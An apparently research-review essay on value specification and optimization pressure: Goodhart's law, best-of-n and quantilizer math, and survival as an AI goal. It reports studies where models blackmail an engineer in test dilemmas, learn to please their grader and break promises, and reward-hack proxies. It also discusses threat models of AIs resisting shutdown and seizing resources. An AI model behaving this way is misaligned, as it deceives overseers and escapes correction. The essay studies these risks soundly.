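Theorem 2 partly relaxes the independence assumption. Marklund and colleagues group outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same value and the values of different cells are still independent. The agent knows the cells, so one fact about a cell determines the value of every outcome in it. The formula is the same, except that a is now the attainability of the cell that is easiest to reach.

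This could lower the minimum a lot, but they argue that it probably doesn't. In a world without chance, if the outcomes in each cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no easier to reach than any of its members, so the number of alternatives stays as large as before.

That argument depends heavily on how the outcomes in a cell are related. Suppose a storm will hit the grid on one day of the year, and the designer wants the power to stay on through it, whatever the date. "The power stays on through a storm on March 3" is attainable only if the storm comes on March 3, so a list of separate outcomes needs up to 365 entries. A cell containing all 365 outcomes is attainable on any date, so one entry is enough. Its members have the same value but are never attainable together, which is the situation the argument excludes. Human concepts often group outcomes this way; "nobody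 gets hurt", for example, covers countless situations that could never occur together.

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studies a different problem in which shared assumptions make a similar difference. A human and an AI exchange messages until they agree, to within a small error, on how good they expect a situation to be. Scott Aaronson had proved that if they start with the same beliefs about which states of the world are likely, the number of messages doesn't depend on how many states there are. Without shared beliefs, Nayebi's method takes a number of messages proportional to the number of states, even if both sides have unlimited computing power. It also takes more messages when they have to agree on more objectives.

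### What AI systems carry over

Someone who thinks that AI systems learn human concepts well would accept the proof but reject its main assumption. Good evidence suggests that language models don't learn values one case at a time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested an Anthropic model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 85 million tokens (word fragments) of very similar dilemmas with well-reasoned responses reduced the rate to about 1%. Just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advised people about their own ethical problems had the same effect.

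Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, looked for such effects more systematically. They trained separate copies of four language models on 49 individual values and measured how each copy's behavior changed with respect to 66 values. Training on one value often shifted others, and the researchers could partly predict these shifts from how similarly a model represented the two values internally (a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be perfect). Similarity between the values' written descriptions predicted almost nothing (0.05), so a developer can't easily tell from a list of values what else a model will learn from them. Some side effects are harmful, as in work the researchers cite where training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

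Prior learning can also greatly shorten the message a designer has to send. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the shortest program they could find that makes an already trained language model good at a task. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised one model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from under 30% to 72%. They tested only math, translation and instruction following, so we don't know whether a short message would suffice for values. The model had also already learned from terabytes of text, and Marklund and colleagues' minimum counts everything the proxy contains about human values, wherever it came from. Earlier training plus a short message might therefore satisfy a minimum of a few gigabytes, but not one of 500 million terabytes.

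Alignment examples can leave open which values a model adopts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. More human feedback may not close all such gaps. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models feedback as a channel of limited capacity, in which people compress their values into judgments and then express those judgments as ratings. Under that assumption, some error remains however much feedback people provide.

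A model may also generalize widely from the wrong concept. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some language models confuse moral goodness with economic worth and grammatical correctness. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a related experiment in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website for their book about superintelligence. Models trained to write flawed code also declared themselves Nazis. Since these bad behaviors appeared together, good behaviors probably do too, which they consider mildly good news about weak AI. But they doubt that a model's internal direction for "goodness" would lead to good outcomes if a superintelligence pushed the world as far as possible along it. For instance, that direction might give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths.

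The experiments show that the independence assumption doesn't hold for language models, so the estimate of millions of terabytes is no longer supported. But they don't show that the true minimum is small. That depends on an unknown number of independent questions about value that remain after a system has learned what people have in common.

Even a goal with plenty of information can fail. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), an agent moves between an ordinary state worth 0, an unpleasant but necessary step worth −1, and a prize worth a large amount. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 and the agent needs about 100 moves to get from one prize to the next, so collecting prizes earns it about 10 per move. If the agent's proxy goal mistakenly values the unpleasant step at 50, the agent scores higher on the proxy by staying there forever. By the true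 values it then earns −1 per move, the worst possible result, even though the proxy is right about the other two states and still values the prize far above everything else. Marklund and colleagues argue that this mistake is easy to make when an AI learns from people's choices, because people often choose things as means to something else.

The designer in that example would soon notice that the agent was stuck, but the model doesn't allow corrections. The theorem on information and Yudkowsky's thesis about complexity have the same limitation. In the simple case with 1,000 groups, an agent that could first find out which outcomes were attainable and then ask about those would need an answer for one group instead of all 1,000, so the minimum would drop from 4,000 bits to 4. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that agents keep learning what people want while they act. This works only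 if people can recognize a safe outcome when the agent describes one, and the agent asks before it acts.

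## How much optimization pressure it takes

Marklund and colleagues proved their bound for an agent that maximizes its target exactly. No real system does that, so we need to know how far short of the maximum an agent can stop and still do serious damage. If the damage starts only very close to the maximum, ordinary systems may never get that far, but if it starts much earlier, a limit on optimization strict enough to be safe might leave the system nearly useless.

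### Measuring pressure

Best-of-n selection is the easiest kind of optimization to measure, and people use it to get better answers from language models. The model writes n answers to a question, a second program scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The model's base distribution is the distribution of answers it gives without selection. Selection applies no optimization pressure at n = 1, and the pressure rises with n.

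Researchers usually measure this pressure as the divergence from the base distribution, which is the same measure D that appears in the theorem about information. For each answer the system might give after selection, you work out how many times likelier the selection has made it and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers the system actually gives. For best-of-n it comes to

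log n − (n−1)/n.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula by replacing each answer's score with its percentile u, which runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Before selection, every percentile is equally likely. After selection, the probability density at u is n·u^(n−1), because any of the n answers can win and the other n−1 must all score lower. The logarithm of that density is log n + (n−1) log u. For a winning answer, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the density averages log n − (n−1)/n, which is the formula.

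With ten answers, the divergence is about 2 bits (1.4 nats). With 1,000 answers it is 8.5 bits (5.9 nats), and with a million it is 18.5 bits. Doubling the number of answers adds roughly one bit, so generating a thousand times as many moves the system only about ten bits further from its base.

We can apply the same measure to the railway junction, where a Boltzmann optimizer controlled two switches. Suppose again that a crash has an initial probability of one in a million. About 1.6 bits of pressure is enough to send almost every pair of trains straight through, which is what people want, while making a crash practically certain takes about 20 bits. The gap between useful and fatal pressure is therefore about 18 bits, and it grows by one bit each time the crash's initial probability halves.

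### Why more pressure stops helping

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants. Two of them, regressional and extremal, lead to very different answers about how much optimization pressure is too much.

The regressional form comes from noise. Suppose an employer hires whoever scores highest on a test, and the score is the sum of ability and luck, which are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. On average, the best of ten applicants will score about 2.2 standard deviations of ability above the mean, and the best of 1,000 will score about 4.6 above it. In both cases, only half of that lead comes from ability. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The person hired will usually be less able than the score suggests, but more applicants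 still mean a better employee on average. With ten applicants or 1,000, hiring on the test achieves 71% of the average gain in ability that hiring on ability would.

The extremal form appears when the relationship between the proxy and the true value changes at extreme scores. Among people with ordinary diets, those who get more vitamin A may well be healthier, but a very large dose is poisonous. Picking the option with the most vitamin A would therefore work well among a few ordinary meals and badly among everything a chemist could make.

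For a Boltzmann optimizer, one formula covers both cases. With U for the true value, T for the target and k for the strength of the optimizer,

change in expected U per unit of k = Cov(U, T).

The right-hand side is the covariance of U and T among the outcomes the agent currently produces. It is positive when higher-scoring outcomes tend to be better. In the bell-curve version of the hiring example, the covariance stays constant, so more pressure always helps. In the vitamin example, it shrinks and then turns negative, and the best stopping point is where it reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues use this condition to find the best setting for a softened form of best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the highest.

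Suppose a scoring program is right about most answers but badly wrong about the ones it scores highest. Each answer's true value equals its score percentile, from 0 to 1, except in the top few percent, where it falls linearly to zero. A random answer is worth about 0.5 on average.

| Share of answers the program misjudges | Best value of n | Expected true value at that n | Value of n at which selection does worse than a random answer |
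|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 0.72 | 31 |
| 0.1% | about 45 | 0.96 | about 1,600 |
| 1 in a million | about 1,400 | 0.999 | about 1.6 million |

When the misjudged share is small, the best number of answers to try is about √(2/share), and selection becomes worse than useless at about 1.6/share. A program that misjudges one answer in 20 is dangerous almost immediately, while one that misjudges one in a million is excellent for anyone who tries a few thousand answers. These cases are pessimistic because I put all the errors at the top of the ranking, where selection is sure to pick them.

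The true value can change direction more than once as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues claim that it can do so at most once, whatever the true values are. Suppose the good answers are those between the 50th and 80th percentiles and those in the top 0.1%. Then the chance of getting a good answer is 30% at n = 1, 39% at n = 2, under 3% at n = 25, and 63% at n = 1,000. For best-of-n, the claim does hold if the true value rises and then falls as the score increases, as it does in the table. Without that condition, someone who sees quality rise or fall as n grows can't be sure that the trend will continue.

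### Nearly right goals and the order of the words

Carlsmith, whose definition of fragility includes intense optimization, asked in the same 2024 essay whether the intensity is necessary. The paperclip maximizer example suggests it isn't. Someone who pursues human values halfheartedly will still make very few paperclips, and an AI that pursues paperclips halfheartedly will make very little that humans value. But human values and paperclips are very different, rather than slightly different, and Carlsmith worries that the example biases people toward thinking every mismatch is this bad.

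Carlsmith suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize before its actions differed radically from those of an AI with the right concepts. The same question arises for people who disagree about whether welfare consists of pleasure or of getting what you want. In ordinary life they would recommend mostly the same policies, because the things that please people are mostly the things they want. Carlsmith therefore thinks optimization has to be somewhat extreme to break the correlation, but he considers it an open question how extreme, and for which differences in values.

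The table supports him. When the scoring program is nearly right, it takes a great deal of selection to do any harm. If the program measured something unrelated to quality, selection would not improve quality at any n. If what it measured traded off against quality, even n = 2 would make the answers worse.

Carlsmith also doubts that a highly intelligent AI would automatically optimize intensely. An AI might get 99% of everything it wants from a small amount of resources and need other galaxies only for the remaining 1%. It would then have much less reason to take risks for those galaxies than the paperclip maximizer, which people usually imagine as valuing each additional galaxy as much as the last. The usual reply is that any superintelligence with values will optimize intensely for them, and Carlsmith doesn't claim to have refuted it.

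Vojtěch Kovařík and Ida Mattsson point out another ambiguity in *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*. People often say that optimizing a misspecified goal will cause human extinction, and this could mean either of two things:

- For virtually every misspecified goal, there is some amount of optimization that would lead to extinction.
- There is some amount of optimization that would lead to extinction for virtually every misspecified goal.

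The second claim is much stronger. Every row in the table has a value of n that makes selection worse than useless, so a version of the first claim is true. But no single n is harmful in every possible row, because for any n, a scoring program with a small enough error would be safe. The first claim is therefore no reason to fear a particular system unless you also know how wrong its target is and how hard it optimizes.

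The second claim follows from the first if you add a premise about how good targets can be. If every scoring program anyone could build misjudged at least one answer in 1,000, then about 1,600 tries would be too many for all of them in the table's setup. Much of the disagreement about fragility is probably about this premise. If Grace is right that more data keeps bringing learned targets closer to the right one, the dangerous amount of pressure keeps rising. But at the maximum, which worried Soares, any error at the top of the scores is fatal.

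### Limits on pressure

If too much optimization pressure is the problem, one response is to use less. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed quantilizers in 2016 to do this with a guarantee. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that people consider fairly safe, such as the actions a human might take in the same situation. It ranks those actions by how well they score on its target, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

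With q = 1%, each action in the top group becomes 100 times as likely, and the probability of every other action drops to zero. So any disaster can become at most 100 times as likely. If a human would cause it one time in a million, the quantilizer will cause it at most one time in 10,000. This holds even if the disaster gets the highest possible score on the target, and nobody has to know in advance what the disaster is. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee does better on the target.

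Best-of-100 has the same guarantee, since the chance that a disaster appears among 100 tries is at most 100 times its chance in one. A limit on divergence alone gives a weaker guarantee. Under best-of-1,000, which has a divergence of 8.5 bits, a one-in-a-million disaster happens at most once in 1,000 times. An agent that deliberately caused the disaster 48% of the time, and behaved normally otherwise, would have almost the same divergence.

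This matters because developers commonly use a penalty on divergence to restrain language models during training on human feedback. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, who showed that such a penalty may not prevent overoptimization if the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous, because a high enough score can offset the penalty.

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the base distribution. If humans would cause the disaster one time in 200, a 1% quantilizer might cause it half the time. The guarantee also covers only one choice. An agent that made 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, would have a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) notes more generally that even rare AI failures can add up to a substantial risk at a large scale.

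Plans with several steps are harder still. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual steps, each of which a human would take once in 100 times, so that a human would take all five once in ten billion times. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, and can make each one 100 times more likely, all five could become certain. Quantilizing the whole plan at once keeps the risk to at most one in 100 million, but then the agent gets only a single factor of 100 for the entire project.

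The guarantee limits the probability of good outcomes as well as bad ones. If a human would find a cure for some disease once in a million attempts, the 1% quantilizer will find it at most once in 10,000. When the value of actions follows a bell curve, the top 1% are on average 2.7 standard deviations better than the mean, while the best of a million would be 4.9 better. This difference may not matter for everyday work, but it matters a great deal for the things people most want from a superintelligence, because humans almost never manage those by themselves.

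Marklund and colleagues prove that some useful amount of pressure nearly always exists. They call the result Goldilocks' Law. In their model, a distribution over the agent's plans is chosen to maximize

λ × (expected proxy score) − (divergence from the base distribution),

where λ is the optimization pressure, and the base distribution spreads its probability evenly over the uninformed plans that achieve the contemporary value. Theorem 3 states that for any amount of information K above zero, however small, there is a proxy containing at most K bits about human values and a λ at which the agent does better than those uninformed plans. The only condition is that some of the plans sometimes turn out better than others.

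The covariance formula makes this unsurprising. Starting from λ = 0, a small increase in pressure improves the outcome if the proxy has any positive correlation with the true value, and even a tiny amount of information can create that correlation. The theorem guarantees some improvement, but it doesn't give the size of the improvement or of the safe λ, and with very little information both could be tiny.

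Developers limit optimization pressure either by keeping a model close to its earlier version during training or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that both methods also limit how much good the system can do, and they consider reducing the risk without losing these benefits an important open problem.

Stopping at the peak also requires knowing where it is, and Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate it in advance for a general-purpose AI. Even with a perfectly specified objective, training would not produce a model that satisfies it exactly, because capacity and data are limited and training stops before it finds the best solution. They argue that without a mathematical description of the resulting errors, we can't distinguish harmless ones from those that strong optimization would turn into disasters. They conclude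 that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

Khalaf and colleagues do locate the peak, using an algorithm called HedgeTune, but it needs true scores for a sample of answers. This is feasible when a slower, better judge is available, but it works much less well for rare errors. A random sample will probably miss them, as it missed the spikes in the forest example, and the algorithm would then suggest more pressure. So Maier and colleagues seem right about the cases that matter most here, though a developer can't tell from their conclusion where to put the limit.

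It is also doubtful that a capable agent would stay limited. An agent that only needs a good enough result might get it by building a maximizer. The quantilizer's guarantee covers this only if the base distribution rarely includes building one, and human programmers build optimizers all the time. Maier and colleagues add that training for performance favors systems that resist restrictions, because restrictions rule out some of the highest-scoring actions. This worry applies most to agents that act in the world over long periods. A language model can't easily change how many answers somebody else's program samples from it, but the people running the program can, and they will be tempted to raise n whenever the scores are still going up.

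### What happens when researchers turn up the pressure

In the standard experiment, from 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied overoptimization in language models. Having humans judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on answers it had labeled and used these as proxies. As they optimized harder against a proxy, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

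They used two optimization methods, best-of-n and reinforcement learning (RL), in which training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. RL moved the model much further from its base than best-of-n did for similar improvement and later damage. A divergence of ten bits therefore means something different for each method, so divergence is mainly useful for comparing different amounts of the same method.

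Khalaf and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with more control. In one setup, a small language model wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The researchers made the proxy agree with the true score except among the answers the proxy scored highest, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. As n increased, the true score of the selected answer rose and then fell, as in the table above. When the disagreement affected only the top 5% of answers, the softened form of selection achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

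In their other setup, the errors arose on their own. They trained proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons between answers, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, which is up to about 12 bits of pressure. With some proxies, the true score showed the familiar peak, and HedgeTune could stop there. With others, even very mild pressure lowered the true score, so the best policy was not to select at all.

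Whether accuracy peaks depends on how answers are scored as well as on the number of tries. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used best-of-n on grade-school math problems, which have checkable answers. With ordinary selection, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. The researchers then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. They lowered the score of any answer for which its predictions were poor, because that answer was probably unlike anything the reward model had learned to judge. With this change, accuracy kept improving as n grew.

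This result supports fixing the target rather than limiting the search, since the system examined as many answers as before. But the method works by discounting unusual answers. The defender of Soares who expected most good futures to look weird would say that it also discards the best ones. The researchers recognize a milder form of this problem when they criticize an earlier method as too conservative because it rejects better answers that are only slightly unusual.

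### When training changes the target

All of these models and experiments keep the target fixed and change how hard something optimizes it. Training may not work like that, because the same process that makes a system more capable can also change what it pursues.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. The researchers tested whether the model was learning to do its tasks or to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work. These usually look the same in training, so the researchers gave copies of each version false beliefs by training them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another learned the reverse.

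Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two beliefs therefore grew from 16 points to 78. (The gap is more informative than the rates, because both sets of documents made the early version more honest than it had been before, perhaps by drawing attention to promises.)

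The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, in which the grader and another authority supposedly disagreed about trivial matters such as quotation mark style. When the supposed disagreement was between two other authorities, the model's sensitivity to it changed comparatively little. So more training seems to have taught the model to follow the grader in particular, not just to follow its documents more closely.

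Alexander Meinke, who worked on the study, says people often confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), he explains that a system hacks its reward when it scores highly by doing something its designers did not intend, and seeks reward when it works out what would be rewarded and acts on that. A model that decides not to cheat on a test because the grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves well as long as it believes a competent grader is watching.

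This effect of optimization pressure differs from the one in the table and may be worse. In the table, a developer would be safe by stopping at the peak, but one who stopped training o3 while its scores were still excellent might already have a model whose good behavior depended on what it predicted the grader would reward.

The evidence that this happens generally is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its RL training, and found no such effect. With one positive and one negative case, we can't tell whether the difference comes from the amount of training, the kind of tasks or the models themselves.

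Several researchers are trying to work out when training should favor one target over another. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a trait's average into the trait's covariance with success and the change that occurs when the trait is passed on. The covariance term is the same covariance formula as before, with any trait in place of the true value. A trait that happens to accompany high rewards will therefore spread, even if it didn't cause them.

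To test this, the researchers trained a model on grade-school math for 20 steps and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. They trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, which removed the second part of the equation. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, but features differed in how much they changed and by what path.

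Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a similar framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which describes quantitatively the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, enough variety in the tasks can make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however unlikely it is at the start, and the variety required follows roughly a power law.

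This is one way complexity and optimization pressure could interact. As the number of training tasks grows, the list of things developers want gets longer, while "do whatever the grader rewards" stays equally short and scores well on every task. If the hypothesis is right, complicated intentions make training more likely to settle on a simple goal that only resembles what the developers intended.

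Gao and colleagues varied the pressure and the quality of the proxy, as did Khalaf and colleagues, and Højmark and colleagues varied the amount of training and the model's beliefs. None of these experiments varied the complexity of the true values separately from the pressure. They provide good evidence that pressure can turn a useful proxy into a harmful one, but they don't show whether this happens sooner when people care about more things.

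A simple calculation suggests that the number of qualities we value may matter less than whether they compete. Suppose an answer has ten equally important qualities that vary independently, each following a bell curve, and the scoring program ignores one of them. Best-of-n then achieves 95% of the improvement it would with a complete program, whether n is 10 or 1,000. If the program ignores five, it achieves 71%. The ignored qualities stay at their ordinary levels because they vary independently of the scored ones. They fall only if they compete with the scored qualities for something, such as space in an answer with a word limit.

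The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could build true scores out of two, ten or fifty separate qualities, train proxies that omit one quality or half of them, and increase n for each. If complexity is harmful in itself, the true score should peak at a smaller n with fifty qualities than with two, even when the proxies start out equally accurate.

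## Human survival as the whole goal

A survival target requires only that humans continue to exist, so it seems to leave little to get wrong. The forum post *Minimum Viable Alignment* asks what the largest acceptable target for a powerful AI would be, and suggests aiming for "anything we could live with" instead of the best possible future. One example is an AI that stays mostly inactive and only prevents anyone from building a superintelligence. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, focus on extinction for a related reason. They expect people to agree more easily on what counts as extinction, or at least on avoiding it, than on what benefits humanity, because people have vague, changeable and often conflicting preferences.

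### Judged by everything people value

Suppose an AI maximizes the probability that humans survive, and it keeps 10,000 people alive in sealed shelters for a billion years. This outcome meets the survival target almost perfectly but fails almost completely by the standard of all human values. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky describes the civilization he would want as one of sentient beings who have enjoyable and varied experiences, and who learn, discover and choose freely. Survival is a subset proxy for these values because it covers at most the existence of sentient beings and omits the rest.

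Freedom does especially badly because it conflicts directly with the goal of survival. Free people start wars, do dangerous research and build rival AI systems, and they might switch off the AI that protects them, so every freedom lowers the probability of survival. An agent that gives freedom no weight would trade all of it for a tiny reduction in risk, so the shelters are part of how it achieves its goal.

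Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a superintelligence that loves symmetry and, for some strange reason, finds it only in humans. It might clone the most symmetrical person alive, or engineer even more symmetrical people, and store them wherever storage takes the fewest resources. They cite chickens as a precedent. Hens are still the best way to get eggs, and farmers who care mainly about the number of eggs keep them in miserable conditions. Breeders have also produced meat chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk.

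The symmetry-lover would abandon humans if it found a better source of what they provide. An AI with a survival target would never replace them with machines, because its goal is the survival of the humans themselves. But the storage argument applies to both, since neither goal includes anything about how the humans live.

Adding one more value may not help much. HotHardware's *Oxford Professor Says Future AI Could Enslave Humans* reports an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which machines commanded to keep humans safe and happy decide to "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

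A survival maximizer could even be worse than a paperclip maximizer. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, calls outcomes worse than everyone dying quickly "hyperexistential". It argues that most simple goals would merely kill us, whereas a small error in an AI that contains a full description of human values could lead to something far worse. If a fault reversed the sign of its goal, the AI would produce whatever people hate most. The entry therefore advises against giving early systems a complete description of human values, especially of the things people consider worse than death.

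A survival target follows this advice, since its reverse is only extinction. But it can lead to a fate worse than death even when nothing malfunctions. The target requires people to exist and gives no weight to how they feel, so a maximizer would prefer a future of endless misery to one without people. In the model with floors, suffering stays at zero if people go extinct but can rise if they survive. The AI would have no reason to cause suffering for its own sake, and sedating everyone might be the easiest way to keep them calm. Still, it wouldn't prevent suffering if doing so used resources that could make survival slightly more likely.

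Survival differs from other single values because survivors would want any lost human values back, whereas Yudkowsky expects nothing to restore them. If survivors kept some control over their lives, they could produce music, friendship and discovery without anyone having to describe these things to the AI. A survival target might therefore protect many values it doesn't include, as long as the AI leaves people alone once they are reasonably safe. A maximizer wouldn't leave them alone, because people who control their own lives add to the risk to their survival.

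### Judged by survival alone

Someone might reply that any future with living humans is good enough. The AI's target is then the same as the person's standard for judging the outcome. The target omits nothing, which makes the second premise of the fragility argument false, and this person has no grounds to complain about the shelters. Anyone who objects has to show that the AI could pursue something that it counts as human survival but the person doesn't.

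Critch and Krueger point out that people need oxygen, liquid water, complex digestible food, a narrow range of temperature and pressure, low radiation, and air and water free of many poisons. A large change in any one of these could kill everyone. But these are facts about how to keep people alive, and a capable AI could work them out for itself, just as it could work out how to make steel for paperclips. Biology is less help in deciding who counts as human and what counts as surviving.

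Frozen embryos are a good test of human survival as a goal. They are biologically human, and some have grown into healthy children after decades in a freezer. They also suit a survival maximizer much better than people do, because they don't start wars or object to anything. A million embryos would fit in a tablespoon, and the AI could scatter copies across many planets. If embryos count as surviving humans, the AI might reasonably conclude that humanity would be safest if nobody were ever born.

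We can exclude embryos by requiring that people be born and alive, but a body on life support that will never wake up meets that requirement. If we also require consciousness, the rule excludes everyone who is asleep, so we might ask only that people be able to wake. An AI could then keep billions of people asleep forever, as long as they were able to wake. Each correction adds something the earlier ones did not imply, as happened with Yudkowsky's attempts to describe worthwhile happiness.

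Altered descendants are a harder case because the right answer is less clear. An AI might breed people to be docile, to hibernate, or to tolerate radiation. If children only have to resemble their parents, many small changes could add up to almost any result. A rule that everyone must stay genetically close to people alive today would forbid some future medicine and eventually ordinary evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to edit it too, much as people who love nature might remove its most agonizing parasites.

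There may be no agreed answer to whether simulated minds count as surviving humans. Critch and Krueger mention Hans Moravec, who in 1988 described people replacing themselves with digital copies of their minds, and Robin Hanson, who has imagined an economy in which such copies, selected and modified for work, do most of the jobs. If only the copies remained, people would disagree about whether humanity had survived in a new form or everyone was dead. Critch and Krueger leave the question open because they suspect it makes little difference to most current safety research, but it makes a large difference to what an AI would do if its whole goal were human survival. Simulated people need no air or food, and the AI can back them up, so a maximizer that counts them as survivors has a strong reason to replace biological humans with them.

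In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly consider an AI that gives some weight to "free people getting what they want". It might count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might digitize everyone to save space and leave them in a simulated world, where the first person to master it rules permanently. They offer these as examples rather than predictions.

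Grace could answer that nobody has to write these definitions by hand, because a language model has already learned that most people wouldn't call a freezer full of embryos a surviving humanity. This is a good answer for embryos and unconscious bodies, though a maximizer would still look for any case where the learned concept was wrong and the result needed fewer resources or carried less risk than free people. It doesn't work as well for simulated minds, because people haven't reached a consensus for the AI to learn.

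Even so, a survival target has far fewer details to get right than a description of all human values. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar concession about a goal that refers to humanity, and to whatever humans are trying to do, instead of listing human preferences. They say that this approach avoids having to load a huge number of separate preferences into an AI with the right tradeoffs, but that it avoids no other difficulty, and developers would still have to convey the right notion of "humanity".

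The edge cases also show that people rarely judge by survival alone. We exclude the unconscious bodies because we think consciousness matters, and many people would exclude docile descendants because they value independence. Someone who says survival is enough usually has in mind people living recognizable lives, so a target of bare survival would omit part of what they want.

### Maximizing survival or securing enough of it

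An AI with the goal of human survival could keep working on it indefinitely, even though humans either survive or they don't. Nate Soares explains why in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk, using the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, with nothing for extra water. The broom can't be certain that the cauldron is full, so it maximizes the probability. Even at 99.9%, it can use spare resources to raise that probability, because the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. It keeps fetching water and floods the workshop. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it then couldn't refill the cauldron.

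The goal of human survival has the same form, with the added problem that it is never completed. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in a million each year. Humanity then has about a 37% chance of lasting another million years. If the AI cuts the annual risk tenfold, the chance rises to 90%. A second tenfold cut raises it to 99%, and a third to 99.9%. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so a maximizer always has a reason to acquire more resources and restrict people a little further.

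A reply to *Minimum Viable Alignment* makes the same point about the AI that the post proposes. A system that only wanted to prevent a second superintelligence might kill everyone and take over the galaxy to make sure one was never built. The post's author agreed that relaxing the target doesn't remove the incentive to seek power, and claimed only that the target might be slightly easier to hit. A target of actual human survival would rule out killing everyone, but not taking over the galaxy.

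An alternative is a threshold, such as "at least N people live freely". A world either meets this condition or doesn't, and adding people beyond N makes it no better. Requiring freedom also rules out the shelters. But if N is 10,000, the AI has no reason to protect the other eight billion people. If N is eight billion and free people decide to have fewer children, the AI can meet its target only by interfering with the freedom it is supposed to protect.

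Free people could also choose to die out. Critch and Krueger distinguish an AI that makes the world unsurvivable from one that leads humanity to an extinction that people could have prevented at every step but didn't. This suggests two survival goals for an AI. It could keep the world fit for humans and leave the rest to them, or it could guarantee that they survive, which would mean overruling them if they chose to die out. The first is closer to what most people would accept, but someone who judges by survival alone should prefer the second.

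A threshold on the number of people doesn't limit optimization pressure by itself. An AI that maximizes the probability that N people live freely can always try to raise that probability further, so it will go on building defenses around them forever. To give it a stopping point, we need a second threshold, on the probability, such as 99% over the next century. The AI can fully meet this condition, but it is unclear what it will do afterward.

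Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) calls agents of this kind satisficers, because they only need their expected score to reach a certain level. The earlier worry that such an agent might build a maximizer applies here too, and Armstrong adds that a self-improving satisficer could turn itself into one. A commenter gives an example in which this is the only way to reach the required level. An agent wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game that begins with a coin toss. It gets eight if it loses the toss, and if it wins, it can take nine or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer would take the nine, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. If it becomes a maximizer first, it will refuse the nine and get ten, which raises its expected number to nine.

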